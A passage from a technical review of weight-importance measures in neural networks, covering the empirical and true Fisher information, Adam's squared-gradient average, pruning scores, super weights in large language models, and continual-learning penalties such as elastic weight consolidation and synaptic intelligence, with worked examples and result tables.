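Mislabelled samples cause the opposite problem, since the model's error on them is large. Wiest trained small two-class networks on 512 points after flipping 5% of the labels. On average over 20 runs, the flipped samples contributed 78% of the sum of the empirical Fisher's diagonal. A method that protects weights by this score would mostly protect the weights that affect the network's outputs on mislabelled samples. The Fisher information, by contrast, depends on the labels only through what the network has learned from them.

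According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical Fisher matches the Fisher information only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of answers and there is enough data to find it. A common defence of the empirical Fisher is that the two agree once the model is good, but high accuracy does not guarantee that these conditions hold. In logistic-regression examples from Kunstner and colleagues, two models of the wrong form classified at least 85% of the samples correctly, while the model of the right form classified 73% correctly. Large networks can also fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives the empirical Fisher towards zero even though the curvature is generally not zero. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), Martens likewise judges the empirical Fisher much less useful as a measure of curvature.

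To avoid this problem, Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing one label per input from the model's predictions and squaring the resulting gradient. This takes as much computation as the empirical Fisher when a method computes either one separately. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the two-weight model, the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 1.4 times the value it estimates. Using the model's most likely label instead of a random one removes the noise but can make the estimate wrong. With squared error, for example, the most likely label is the prediction itself, so the gradient is always zero.

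### Moving a weight and removing it

Near a minimum, changing one weight wᵢ by δ raises the loss by about ½Fᵢδ², where Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the Fisher diagonal. If every weight changes by the same small amount, the ranking of weights by damage depends only on Fᵢ. Removing a weight changes it by its whole value, so the ranking then depends on Fᵢwᵢ².

The two rankings can be opposite. Suppose the two-weight model has the input (2, 0.5), the weights 0.1 and 2, and the correct answer 1.2, which it predicts exactly.

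| Weight | Fisher diagonal | Loss after moving it by 0.1 | Loss after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00125 | 0.5 |

Moving the small weight does 16 times as much damage as moving the large one by the same amount, but removing it does 1/25 as much damage as removing the large one. A pruning method should therefore delete the small weight, while a method that limits small changes should restrict it more than the large one.

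The difference is greatest for a weight of zero. In the earlier example, the third input is 4 and its weight is 0, so the weight has a Fisher information of 16 and a saliency of 0.

The Fisher diagonal on its own also changes when a ReLU unit is rescaled. In the version with a hidden unit, the rescaling by 10 from the second section raises the Fisher information of v from 6.25 to 625, while the saliency of v stays at 3.125. A score for small movements should change in this way, because Adam's steps have roughly the same size whatever the scale of the gradient, and after rescaling, a step of 0.01 in v changes the prediction ten times as much as before.

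Published methods use both measures and often justify them with the same curvature argument. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) uses a running average of squared gradients, without the squared weight, to decide which parameters to isolate while fine-tuning a language model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a similar average by the squared weight to decide what to prune. Each choice suits its purpose, but a parameter that scores high in one method doesn't necessarily score high in the other.

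### Five ways to compute the diagonal

Elastic weight consolidation, a popular method for reducing forgetting, uses the Fisher diagonal to penalise changes to weights. The original paper didn't explain how to compute the diagonal, and later papers rarely do. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways to compute it.

| Version | Samples used | Labels used | Squaring |
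|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All old training data | Every class, weighted by its predicted probability | Sample by sample |
| Exact, 500 samples | 500 chosen at random | Every class, weighted by its predicted probability | Sample by sample |
| Sampled label | All old training data | One drawn from the model's predictions | Sample by sample |
| Observed label | All old training data | The correct one | Sample by sample |
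| Batched | All old training data | The correct one | After combining the gradients of 128 samples |

The exact version needs a separate gradient for every class on every sample, versions with a single label need one gradient per sample, and the batched version needs one per 128 samples. The batched version probably exists because the software library PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Van de Ven notes that the popular continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use the batched version, and thinks it is probably the most common one in the field.

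The tests used handwritten digits (Split MNIST) and small photographs (Split CIFAR-10). Each dataset's ten classes were split into a sequence of five two-class tasks, and the network had a separate output layer for each task. Van de Ven ran every version 30 times with a wide range of penalty strengths. The table gives each version's total training time and its average final accuracy at the best penalty strength.

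| Version | Digits: accuracy | Digits: time | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 121 s | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 samples | 98.93% | 58 s | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled label | 99.12% | 101 s | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Observed label | 99.12% | 100 s | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched | 99.11% | 58 s | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 53 s | 69.53% | 627 s |

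On the digits, all five versions performed about equally well. On the photographs, the exact version was 1.6 percentage points better than the one with observed labels, and with only 500 samples it kept most of that lead while using about as much computation as the batched version. Van de Ven calls the differences between versions significant, but the evidence seems weaker than that. The standard errors were between 0.65 and 0.77 points, so if the runs were independent, the largest gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error. Using any of the versions clearly helped, by about 14 points.

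The best penalty strength varied much more than the accuracy. On the digits, the batched version needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact version. Batch size explains part of this difference. As described in the third section, if the software averages the gradients before squaring them, the result near a minimum is about 128 times smaller. Using observed labels reduces the values further when the network fits its data well. A researcher who copies a penalty strength from another paper may therefore apply almost no protection, or far too much.

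Van de Ven recommends that researchers state which version they use, avoid borrowing penalty strengths, and compute the diagonal exactly. If time is short, they should reduce the number of samples before making other approximations. Exact computation is easy with two classes per task, but with a thousand classes it needs a thousand gradients per sample, so drawing one label from the model becomes more attractive. A streaming learner has no stored data from which to choose 500 samples, but it can update the empirical Fisher without another backward pass, or use one extra backward pass per sample for a label drawn from its own predictions.

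### Reusing the optimizer's squared gradients

Kingma and Ba suggested that v, the average Adam already keeps for each weight, comes close to the Fisher diagonal, but they didn't test this. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), Li, Dangel and colleagues examined whether v could replace a separately computed diagonal.

Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, differs from the empirical Fisher in two main ways. Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, and v includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights had other values. With the usual setting of β₂ = 0.999, v effectively covers about the last 1,000 steps.

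If the labels came from the model, squaring the gradients after averaging them instead of before would change only the scale. The gradients of different samples would be independent with an average of zero, so the products of gradients from different samples would also average to zero. This need not hold for observed labels. In the two-weight model, a batch that contains the answers 3 and 2 for the same input has an average gradient of zero and adds nothing to v. When the same samples are processed one at a time, they add squared gradients of 0.25 and 1.

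Li and colleagues tested the substitution in six settings. They compared v with the empirical Fisher, so the results don't show how close v is to the Fisher information itself. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the settings and the time it took to compute the empirical Fisher. Loading v took less than a second.

| Use of the diagonal | Empirical Fisher | Adam's v | Neither | Time saved |
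|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 | 8.1 hours |
| Merging text classifiers | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 7 minutes |
| Pruning 75% of an image network | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 | 2.5 seconds |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 | 12 minutes |
| Elastic weight consolidation, photographs | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 | 21 minutes |

The sixth setting used the diagonals to predict which training task would best prepare a network for another task. Computing the empirical Fisher took over 14 hours. Both versions beat a ranking by dataset size, and which did better depended on the measure.

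The largest advantage for v came in merging language models, using each model's last checkpoint. With the best checkpoints instead, the empirical Fisher scored 59.0 and v scored 55.1. Li and colleagues suggest that v becomes more reliable as the weights settle. The baselines that used neither diagonal were also easy to beat. The pruning baseline, for example, removed weights at random.

In one continual-learning test, a penalty based on v gave much lower accuracy than no penalty. The network learned a sequence of shuffled-digit tasks and then had to recognise digits from all of them without being given the task each image came from. Accuracy was 48.3% with the empirical Fisher, 46.7% with no penalty and 29.6% with v. When the network was given the task, accuracy was 94.5% with v and 94.6% with the empirical Fisher.

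The scale of v affects a penalty but not a ranking. Li and colleagues multiplied v by the number of samples used for the ordinary Fisher and tuned the penalty around that value. When they used v without this adjustment on the photographs, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 61.5%, no better than with no penalty. Shortening Adam's memory by setting β₂ to 0.95 gave 72.8% accuracy.

Jang and colleagues ran a more demanding test of pruning, on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They scored each weight by ½vw² and removed weights gradually while training continued. On a model with 125 million parameters, they compared v with an empirical Fisher recomputed from 128, 512 or 2,048 text samples, and found no consistent benefit from the extra computation. With 70% of the weights removed, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 30.8 with v and between 31.0 and 31.3 with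 the recomputed values. With 90% removed, it was 43.8 with v and between 43.8 and 44.5 with the recomputed values.

The same experiments compared ½vw² with other scores, ranking weights across the whole network. With 90% of weights pruned, magnitude gave a perplexity of 54.8 and a first-order score gave 54.3. The gap between the first-order score and ½vw² is much larger than Laurent and colleagues' results would suggest. This may be partly because the first-order score here used Adam's running average of the gradient itself, in which positive and negative values cancel.

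Adam's success is not evidence that v approximates the Fisher well. In *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, Paka-Hegde (2026) trained a 692-parameter network and found that Adam's steps differed greatly from those based on the full Fisher matrix, yet Adam reached the lowest training loss of the methods tested. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that squared gradients may help optimizers by shortening steps where the gradient is noisy, which doesn't require measuring curvature.

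A streaming learner has no batches in which gradients can cancel, so v is a running average of the empirical Fisher. But if each task lasts 5,000 samples and β₂ is 0.999, all earlier tasks together make up less than 1% of v by the end of the current one. Protecting older tasks would require saving a copy of v before each task switch, and a streaming learner can't anticipate the switches.

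## How closely the approximations follow true utility

To check a utility estimate, researchers delete weights one at a time, record the true changes in loss, and see whether the estimate ranks the weights in the same order. They usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The estimates do well on this test in one very small network, and for whole filters in larger networks. For single weights in language models, the evidence is less direct and less encouraging.

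### A test on 300 weights

Elsayed and Mahmood ran the most direct test, on the 300-weight network for which they computed true utility throughout training. The five inputs are random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the correct output is the sum of two of them, so the network has to learn to ignore the other three. They trained it by SGD with a step size of 0.01. At every step, they compared the ranking of the weights by true utility with five other rankings.

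Second-order utility had the highest correlation with true utility throughout training. First-order utility became less accurate once learning levelled off. The squared gradient's correlation rose during training but stayed below that of first-order utility. Magnitude's correlation started small and shrank, and the correlation for a random ordering stayed at zero, as expected.

Elsayed and Mahmood suggest that first-order utility gets worse because the gradients zigzag near the solution. The two-weight model, which predicts 2.5, shows how this can happen if that prediction is off by only 0.1.

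| Correct answer | First-order utility of w₁, w₂ | True utility of w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.05, 0.2 | 0.175, 2.2 |
| 2.4 | −0.05, −0.2 | 0.075, 1.8 |

The ranking of the weights by true utility is the same in both rows, but the first-order ranking reverses when the error changes sign. Near a solution, errors are small and often change sign between samples, so the first-order ranking can be right on one sample and reversed on the next. Second-order utility equals true utility in both rows.

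The test network is close to a best case for second-order utility. HesScale's second derivatives are exact here because the network has only one output, and HesScale's approximation consists of ignoring interactions between outputs. With ReLU units, the squared error is also exactly quadratic in each outgoing weight, and in each incoming weight unless deleting it switches the unit on or off. In a deep classifier, HesScale's second derivatives are inexact and the loss can be far from quadratic. The test therefore shows that the expansion ranks weights well when its assumptions nearly hold, but it is weak evidence about larger networks where they don't.

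The comparison also puts the squared gradient and magnitude at a disadvantage, because neither can be negative and so neither can rank a harmful weight below a useless one. Elsayed and Mahmood didn't test the Fisher-based saliency, which estimates the effect of deleting a weight and would have been a fairer comparison than the squared gradient alone.

A rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the scores, which matter to a learner that scales each weight's update by its utility. In their main experiments on protecting weights, Elsayed and Mahmood use first-order utility to keep the comparison with other first-order methods fair. First-order utility ranked weights less well in this test, though they average it over many samples in those experiments.

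### Whole filters in image networks

Molchanov and colleagues (2019) had earlier compared estimates with the measured effects of deletion in much larger networks, but for whole filters instead of single weights. They attached one of Mozer and Smolensky's coefficients to each filter's output and scored the filter by the square of its first-order utility. To find the true values, they zeroed each filter in turn and measured the change in loss on a few thousand ImageNet photographs.

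The table shows the rank correlations with the true values. The within-layer figures are averages over separate rankings of each layer's filters.

| Network | First-order, all layers | Magnitude, all layers | First-order, within layers | Magnitude, within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.587 | 0.870 | 0.651 |
| VGG11 | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.974 | 0.603 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.300 | 0.849 | 0.737 |

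The first-order score ranked the filters very well across all layers. Magnitude did worse everywhere, and in DenseNet-201 it was weak mainly at comparing filters from different layers, as expected if each layer has its own arbitrary scale. In VGG11, the sizes of the first-order scores were less reliable than their order, and their Pearson correlation with true utility was 0.798.

Adding curvature helped a little. On ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on small photographs, the curvature term raised the first-order score's correlation with true utility from 0.924 to 0.957. The correlation was 0.901 for the Optimal Brain Damage formula and 0.861 for magnitude.

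The position of the coefficient mattered much more. On the same network, the first-order correlation fell from 0.924 to 0.295 when Molchanov and colleagues placed the coefficients before batch normalization instead of after it. Batch normalization rescales each filter's output to a standard mean and spread across the batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. It therefore undoes a small change in the coefficient, such as from 1 to 0.9, which makes the derivative almost zero, but it cannot restore a filter whose coefficient is 0. This probably explains the low correlation, since the derivative misses the effect of deleting the filter. Using each sample's gradient separately raised the correlation to 0.900, which fits this explanation because the effects cancel only when summed over the batch.

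These correlations don't show whether the estimate has the right sign, because Molchanov and colleagues squared both the estimates and the true changes. They also don't show that the estimate is as accurate for single weights as for filters, since a filter's score combines the effects of many weights.

A good match with true utility also doesn't guarantee a good network after retraining. Feng and colleagues compared the scores of the parameters they pruned with the final test accuracy and found a Kendall coefficient of 0.046 for first-order scores and −0.006 for magnitude. Neither coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the results don't favour either method, although Feng and colleagues conclude that first-order pruning fails while magnitude behaves as intended.

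### Deleting the highest and lowest scores

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored individual weights in language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their score is first-order utility under another name. They trained the models on coding, arithmetic or common-sense tasks, ranked the weights of all the attention and feed-forward layers together, and set small groups of weights to zero.

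Datta and colleagues removed about 1,500 weights from LLaMA3.2-3B, or one in every two million. Performance fell to near zero on most of the tests, whether they removed the weights with the highest scores or those with the lowest. Removing the same number of weights chosen by magnitude or gradient alone didn't consistently have this effect.

The kind of damage depended on which weights were removed. Another model, Qwen3-4B, was asked how much each person gets if Greg and his three younger siblings share $20. It just repeated a single token with its 8,000 highest-scoring weights removed. With the 8,000 lowest-scoring weights removed, it wrote fluently but divided the money by three instead of four.

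First-order utility predicts the collapse after removing the weights with the highest scores. But the lowest scores are negative, so removing those weights should have lowered the loss. Datta and colleagues attribute both results to sensitivity. They prove that if each weight changes by a small percentage, the scores determine the change in loss, so the weights with the largest positive or negative scores matter most. The theorem covers only small changes, however, and deleting a weight changes it by 100%.

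This may be because the estimate has the wrong sign for these weights. In the two-weight model, a positive contribution has a negative first-order utility whenever the prediction is too high, but deleting that contribution still raises the loss if it is more than twice the error. The largest contribution is the most likely to exceed this threshold, as w₂ does when the correct answer is 2.4, yet it gets the lowest score.

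Deletions can also help individually but do harm together. Suppose, as before, that both weights contribute 2 and the model predicts 4, but the correct answer is now 2.5. Deleting either weight reduces the prediction to 2 and lowers the loss by 1.0. Deleting both reduces it to 0 and raises the loss by 2.0. Each weight has a negative true utility, even though the model needs one of them. With 1,500 weights, about 1.1 million pairs might interact, and the individual scores include none of these interactions.

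Some evidence from image networks supports this second explanation. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) found that signed scores performed worse than absolute ones even when both came from exact deletions, so errors in estimating the sign can't have been the cause. *OrthoReg* (2020) criticises pruning methods that add up the scores of individual filters, because this assumes that filters are independent, but earlier work found that representations within a layer are highly correlated.

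Recomputing the scores between deletions reduces this problem. On ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) found that scores computed once worked clearly worse than scores updated after each round of pruning. On ResNet-101, removing 10,000 filters in one step gave a final error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for gradual removal, although they retrained the network in both cases. Datta and colleagues ranked the weights once and removed each group together.

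The reported results can't show which of the two explanations is right, because they give task performance for groups of weights rather than the loss after each deletion. Deleting the 1,500 lowest-scoring weights one at a time would show which is right, and would take only 1,500 extra passes over the test data.

Datta and colleagues also found that the average score was close to zero in every layer. This average is proportional to the slope of the loss when all the layer's weights grow by the same percentage, and training tends to make that slope small. Positive and negative scores therefore roughly cancel in a trained model. If negative scores reliably marked harmful weights, those weights would do about as much damage in a good model as the other weights do good, which seems unlikely.

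This weakens the case for using signed first-order scores to decide which weights to protect. A learner that follows these scores would leave the lowest-scoring weights free to change, although the model may depend on them. A small step against the gradient would still lower the loss on the current sample, but many steps in the same direction, or later samples that push the weights elsewhere, could harm the model.

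The size of the score seems more useful than its sign when weights move only a little. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, moves each weight slightly. Datta and colleagues kept 5% or 10% of the groups of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. LLaMA3.2-3B solved 35.2% of coding problems when they kept the groups with the largest average absolute scores, compared with 34.8% when they chose groups by an Optimal Brain Surgeon score, 29.7% by magnitude and 29.2% at random. On Gemma3-12B, all four methods scored between 52% and 54%, so the advantage may depend on the model.

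### Super weights

A single weight can have a very large true utility. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a weight in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, whose removal makes the model produce gibberish. For comparison, they kept this "super weight" and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight.

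The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of text, and average accuracy on seven tests. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the change in its logarithm equals the change in average loss.

| Weights removed from Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 | – |
| The super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 | 5.36 |
| The 7,000 largest others | 69.2% | 6.08 | 0.07 |

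Removing this one weight raises the loss about 77 times as much as removing the other 7,000 together. Most models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. All were in the feed-forward block's output matrix, mostly in early layers.

The super weight multiplies a large activation to produce an even larger one, which connections that skip over layers then carry through the rest of the model. Deleting the weight shrinks this activation by 75% and makes the model much more likely to output common words and punctuation. The probability of a comma, for example, rises about tenfold. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

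Gradient-based estimates may badly underestimate the utility of a super weight. Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that modest increases improved accuracy very slightly. This suggests that the loss is fairly flat near the weights' current values, even though it is very high when they are set to zero. Yu and colleagues didn't compute first- or second-order utility for these weights, so the underestimate remains a guess.

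The super weights were found by looking for spikes in activations instead. If one input to a layer and one of its outputs are both unusually large, the weight connecting them is a candidate. One forward pass on any prompt is enough to find a candidate, and a second pass with that weight set to zero gives its true utility on that prompt. So although exact utility is impractical to compute for every weight, it is easy to compute for a short list of candidates.

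A rank correlation would barely change if an estimate missed a super weight. If an estimate ranks n weights perfectly except that it puts the most important one last, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.98 for 300 weights and almost exactly 1 for 7 billion. A method that uses such an estimate to protect weights could therefore leave the most important one unprotected.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models by deleting the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In Mistral-7B, deleting one weight made perplexity too large to compute. In OLMo-1B, deleting two raised it from 13 to about 48,000. The same positions also seem to matter whatever the input, since nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples tested.

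In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix, with almost no effect. They take this as evidence that not all language models have super weights. But they chose these weights by magnitude, not by activation spikes, so they may have missed the important ones. The result is better evidence against magnitude as a measure of utility. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, are larger than those in OLMo-1B but had no measurable effect when removed.

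Importance may also be concentrated in a few of a model's larger components. Mixture-of-experts models divide their work among sub-networks called experts, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these are crucial.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, a model with more than a billion weights, on four-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the matrices where most super weights lie, excluding the super weights, accuracy rose to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. The groups of largest weights include far more than the two known super weights, so the experiment doesn't show which weights caused the damage.

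## Protecting weights with a penalty on change

A common way to use the weights' scores while the network learns something new is to add a penalty to the new task's loss. The penalty grows as weights move away from their old values, and it grows fastest for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. A weight's importance is the factor that sets how fast the penalty grows for that weight.

### Elastic weight consolidation

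The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. Suppose a network has to learn task A and then task B. It first trains on task A in the usual way. EWC then stores the final weights, w*, and computes the Fisher diagonal F on task A's data. During task B, the network minimises

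L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the loss on task B, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is the sum over all weights of ½Fᵢδ², the fifth section's estimate of the damage from moving a weight. It therefore estimates how much the new weights raise the loss on task A, ignoring interactions between weights.

In the two-weight model, suppose task A has the input (1, 2) and the answer 2.5, which the weights (0.5, 1) predict exactly. The Fisher diagonal is (1, 4). Task B has the input (1, 1) and the answer 3, but the model initially predicts 1.5. The table shows where training on task B ends with no penalty, with a penalty that gives both weights an importance of 2.5, and with EWC at λ = 1.

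| Penalty | Final weights | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25, 1.75 | 2.53 | 0 |
| Equal importance | 0.83, 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| EWC | 1.17, 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

EWC does the same damage to task A as the equal penalty but learns more of task B, because it moves w₁ four times as far as w₂. Neither method reaches the weights (3.5, −0.5), which solve both tasks exactly. Reaching them requires large changes whose effects on task A cancel, but a diagonal penalty penalizes each change separately. EWC's penalty at these weights is 9, although the loss on task A is zero.

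Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value and is stiffer for important weights. The penalty's gradient for a weight is λFᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*), which is zero when task B begins, so the first step is the same as without a penalty.

The formula also has a Bayesian reading, in which training looks for the most probable weights given the data. If the two tasks' data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

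log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last term doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything that task A contributes, through the distribution of the weights given task A's data. This distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC replaces it with a normal distribution centred on w*, whose precision (one divided by the variance) is the Fisher diagonal. Statisticians call this a Laplace approximation. The quadratic penalty is minus the logarithm of this normal distribution, up to a constant.

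Taken literally, the Bayesian reading also determines λ, though researchers tune it in practice. The log-probabilities are sums over samples, so if the loss and the Fisher diagonal are averages, λ should equal the number of samples in task A divided by the number in task B.

In the original experiments, a network learned a series of shuffled-digit tasks. With plain SGD, it forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned new tasks while remembering earlier ones, and its error rate grew only modestly as tasks accumulated. When the shuffles differed greatly, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but shared weights near the output.

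Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. These agents had other help, including a module that recognised the current game and a few parameters specific to each one. In a replication that reuses the original title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2025) confirmed that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, and found that it slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

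With more than two tasks, EWC can use a separate penalty for each earlier task. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) argues that this version keeps more information about those tasks than later methods that use a single penalty. But a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty, so the learner only has to store each weight's total importance and an importance-weighted average of its old values.

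A later version also adds up the importances but measures movement from the most recent weights. If a weight ended task A at 1 and task B at 2, with equal importance for both, the separate penalties pull it towards 1.5 and the later version pulls it towards 2. The value 2 is already a compromise between the tasks, because task A's penalty was active during task B. In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) describes the later version as theoretically sounder and reports that it performed better.

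### Other measures of importance

Synaptic intelligence (SI), from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures importance during training instead of afterwards. It credits each weight with its share of the fall in loss,

ωᵢ = −Σ gᵢ Δwᵢ

which is the sum that Karnin had used for pruning. At the end of the task, SI divides this by the squared distance Dᵢ² that the weight has moved since the task began:

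Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Dᵢ² + ξ)

The constant ξ keeps the result finite for weights that hardly moved. The penalty is c Σᵢ Ωᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², where c sets its strength. Suppose the loss is quadratic, the weights don't interact, training reaches the minimum, and ξ = 0. Then Ωᵢ is half the second derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ, so SI with c = 1 gives the same penalty as EWC with λ = 1.

When these conditions fail, ξ can matter a lot. In the third section's example of Karnin's method, w₁ moved from −0.5 to 0.5 and w₂ from 0.9 to 1, and their shares of the fall in loss were 1.1 and 0.22. Without ξ, their importances are 1.1 and 22, whereas their half-curvatures are 0.5 and 2. With ξ = 0.1, the importances are 1.0 and 2.0. Adding ξ therefore reduces the ratio between the importances from 20 to 2, when the correct ratio is 4.

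Memory-aware synapses (MAS), a method from 2018, measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the network's output is to it, calculated as the average absolute derivative of the output's size with respect to that weight. The calculation requires no labels. In the two-weight model with the input (1, 2), the importances are 1 and 2, which are the square roots of the Fisher diagonal's entries.

RWalk (Riemannian Walk, 2018) scores each weight by adding its Fisher diagonal entry to a modified SI score. The modified score divides the weight's share of the fall in loss by the resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, instead of by the squared distance the weight moved.

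Benzing found that SI and MAS both come close to the square root of the Fisher information. The two-weight model shows why for MAS. For SI, it happens because the estimate of each weight's share of the fall in loss is biased. Training computes gradients from small batches, so each one is the true gradient g plus noise σ. With plain SGD and a step size of 1, the weight's share should average g². But SI multiplies the noisy gradient by a step that contains the same noise, which gives (g + σ)². This averages to g² plus the variance of the noise.

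Benzing tested which part matters by building one version of SI that removes the bias by using two independent batches, and another that keeps only the bias. The table shows average accuracy after all the tasks.

| Importance | Shuffled digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
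| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The bias alone worked at least as well as SI, so SI's success doesn't depend on crediting weights correctly for the fall in loss. With Adam, each step is roughly the gradient divided by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. The noise terms in SI's sum are therefore squared gradients divided by √v, and their sum is roughly proportional to √v.

This explanation predicts that SI will get worse with larger batches, because their gradients contain less noise. With batches of 2,048, its accuracy fell to 96.2% on the digits and 70.0% on the photographs. A method that computed importance directly from squared gradients kept its accuracy at 97.1% and 74.4%.

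The choice between the Fisher information, its square root and MAS hardly mattered in these tests, with differences of at most 0.6 points. In theory, the square root has a drawback, because its penalty depends on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit. EWC's penalty stays the same when the unit is rescaled, because the importance and the squared movement change by inverse factors.

### Boundaries, storage and strength

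In their original form, all these methods need a signal that a task has ended. EWC computes the Fisher diagonal at each task switch, and SI updates its importances and stored weights at the same point. If a learner replaced the stored weights after every sample, the penalty would have no effect, because the current weights would never be far from the stored ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agents could work without this signal only because they had the module for recognising games.

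EWC stores an old value and an importance for every weight, which adds 563,400 numbers for the digit network with 281,700 weights. SI also stores a running sum for each weight. For a large language model, this is equivalent to storing two or three more copies of the model, unless training changes only a small set of added weights.

The penalty strength is the hardest part to choose. For SI, Zenke and colleagues expected c = 1 to weight old and new tasks equally, but noise inflates the importance values, so c usually has to be smaller. For EWC, the best λ depends on the task and, as van de Ven showed, on how the software computes the Fisher diagonal. Across five kinds of task, Wiest selected λ values for ordinary EWC ranging from 0.111 for labelling the pixels of photographs to 900,000 for an image generator.

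A very strong penalty can also make training unstable. With plain SGD and step size α, the penalty multiplies a weight's distance from its old value by 1 − αλFᵢ at each step, so if αλFᵢ exceeds 2, the weight overshoots its old value by more each time. Researchers normally choose the strength by training on the whole sequence of tasks several times and testing on the old ones, which a learner that sees each sample only once can't do.

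### Why well-fitted samples get little protection

A classifier's last layer computes a number zₖ for each class k, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the correct class is c, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zₖ is pₖ. The derivative of −z_c is −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Together they give

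∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A weight that multiplies the activation hⱼ on its way into logit k has the gradient (pₖ − yₖ)hⱼ, so the sample adds (pₖ − yₖ)²hⱼ² to the empirical Fisher. When the model is almost certain of the correct answer, every difference pₖ − yₖ is close to zero. Weights in lower layers receive their gradients through the same differences, so the sample adds almost nothing to the importance of any weight.

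Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that much of EWC's poor performance arises because it computes importance at the end of a task, when the network fits most of the task's samples well. The weights those samples depend on then look unimportant, so the next task can overwrite them.

The low scores are accurate for very small movements, which hardly change the loss on a well-fitted sample. But training on a new task can move weights far enough that the scores underestimate the damage. For EWC's penalty to match the damage from removing the single contribution of 10 in the earlier logistic model, λ would need to be about 7 million with the empirical Fisher and about 300 with the Fisher information. Drawing labels from the model, as the Fisher information does, therefore reduces the underestimate but doesn't remove it, and no single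 λ can correct it for every sample.

Two fixes published in 2026 change how much each sample counts. For a two-class classifier, the table shows the factor that multiplies hⱼ² for weights leading to the observed class. The last column omits a small damping term.

| Probability of the observed label | Empirical Fisher | Fisher | Logit reversal | Level-set normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
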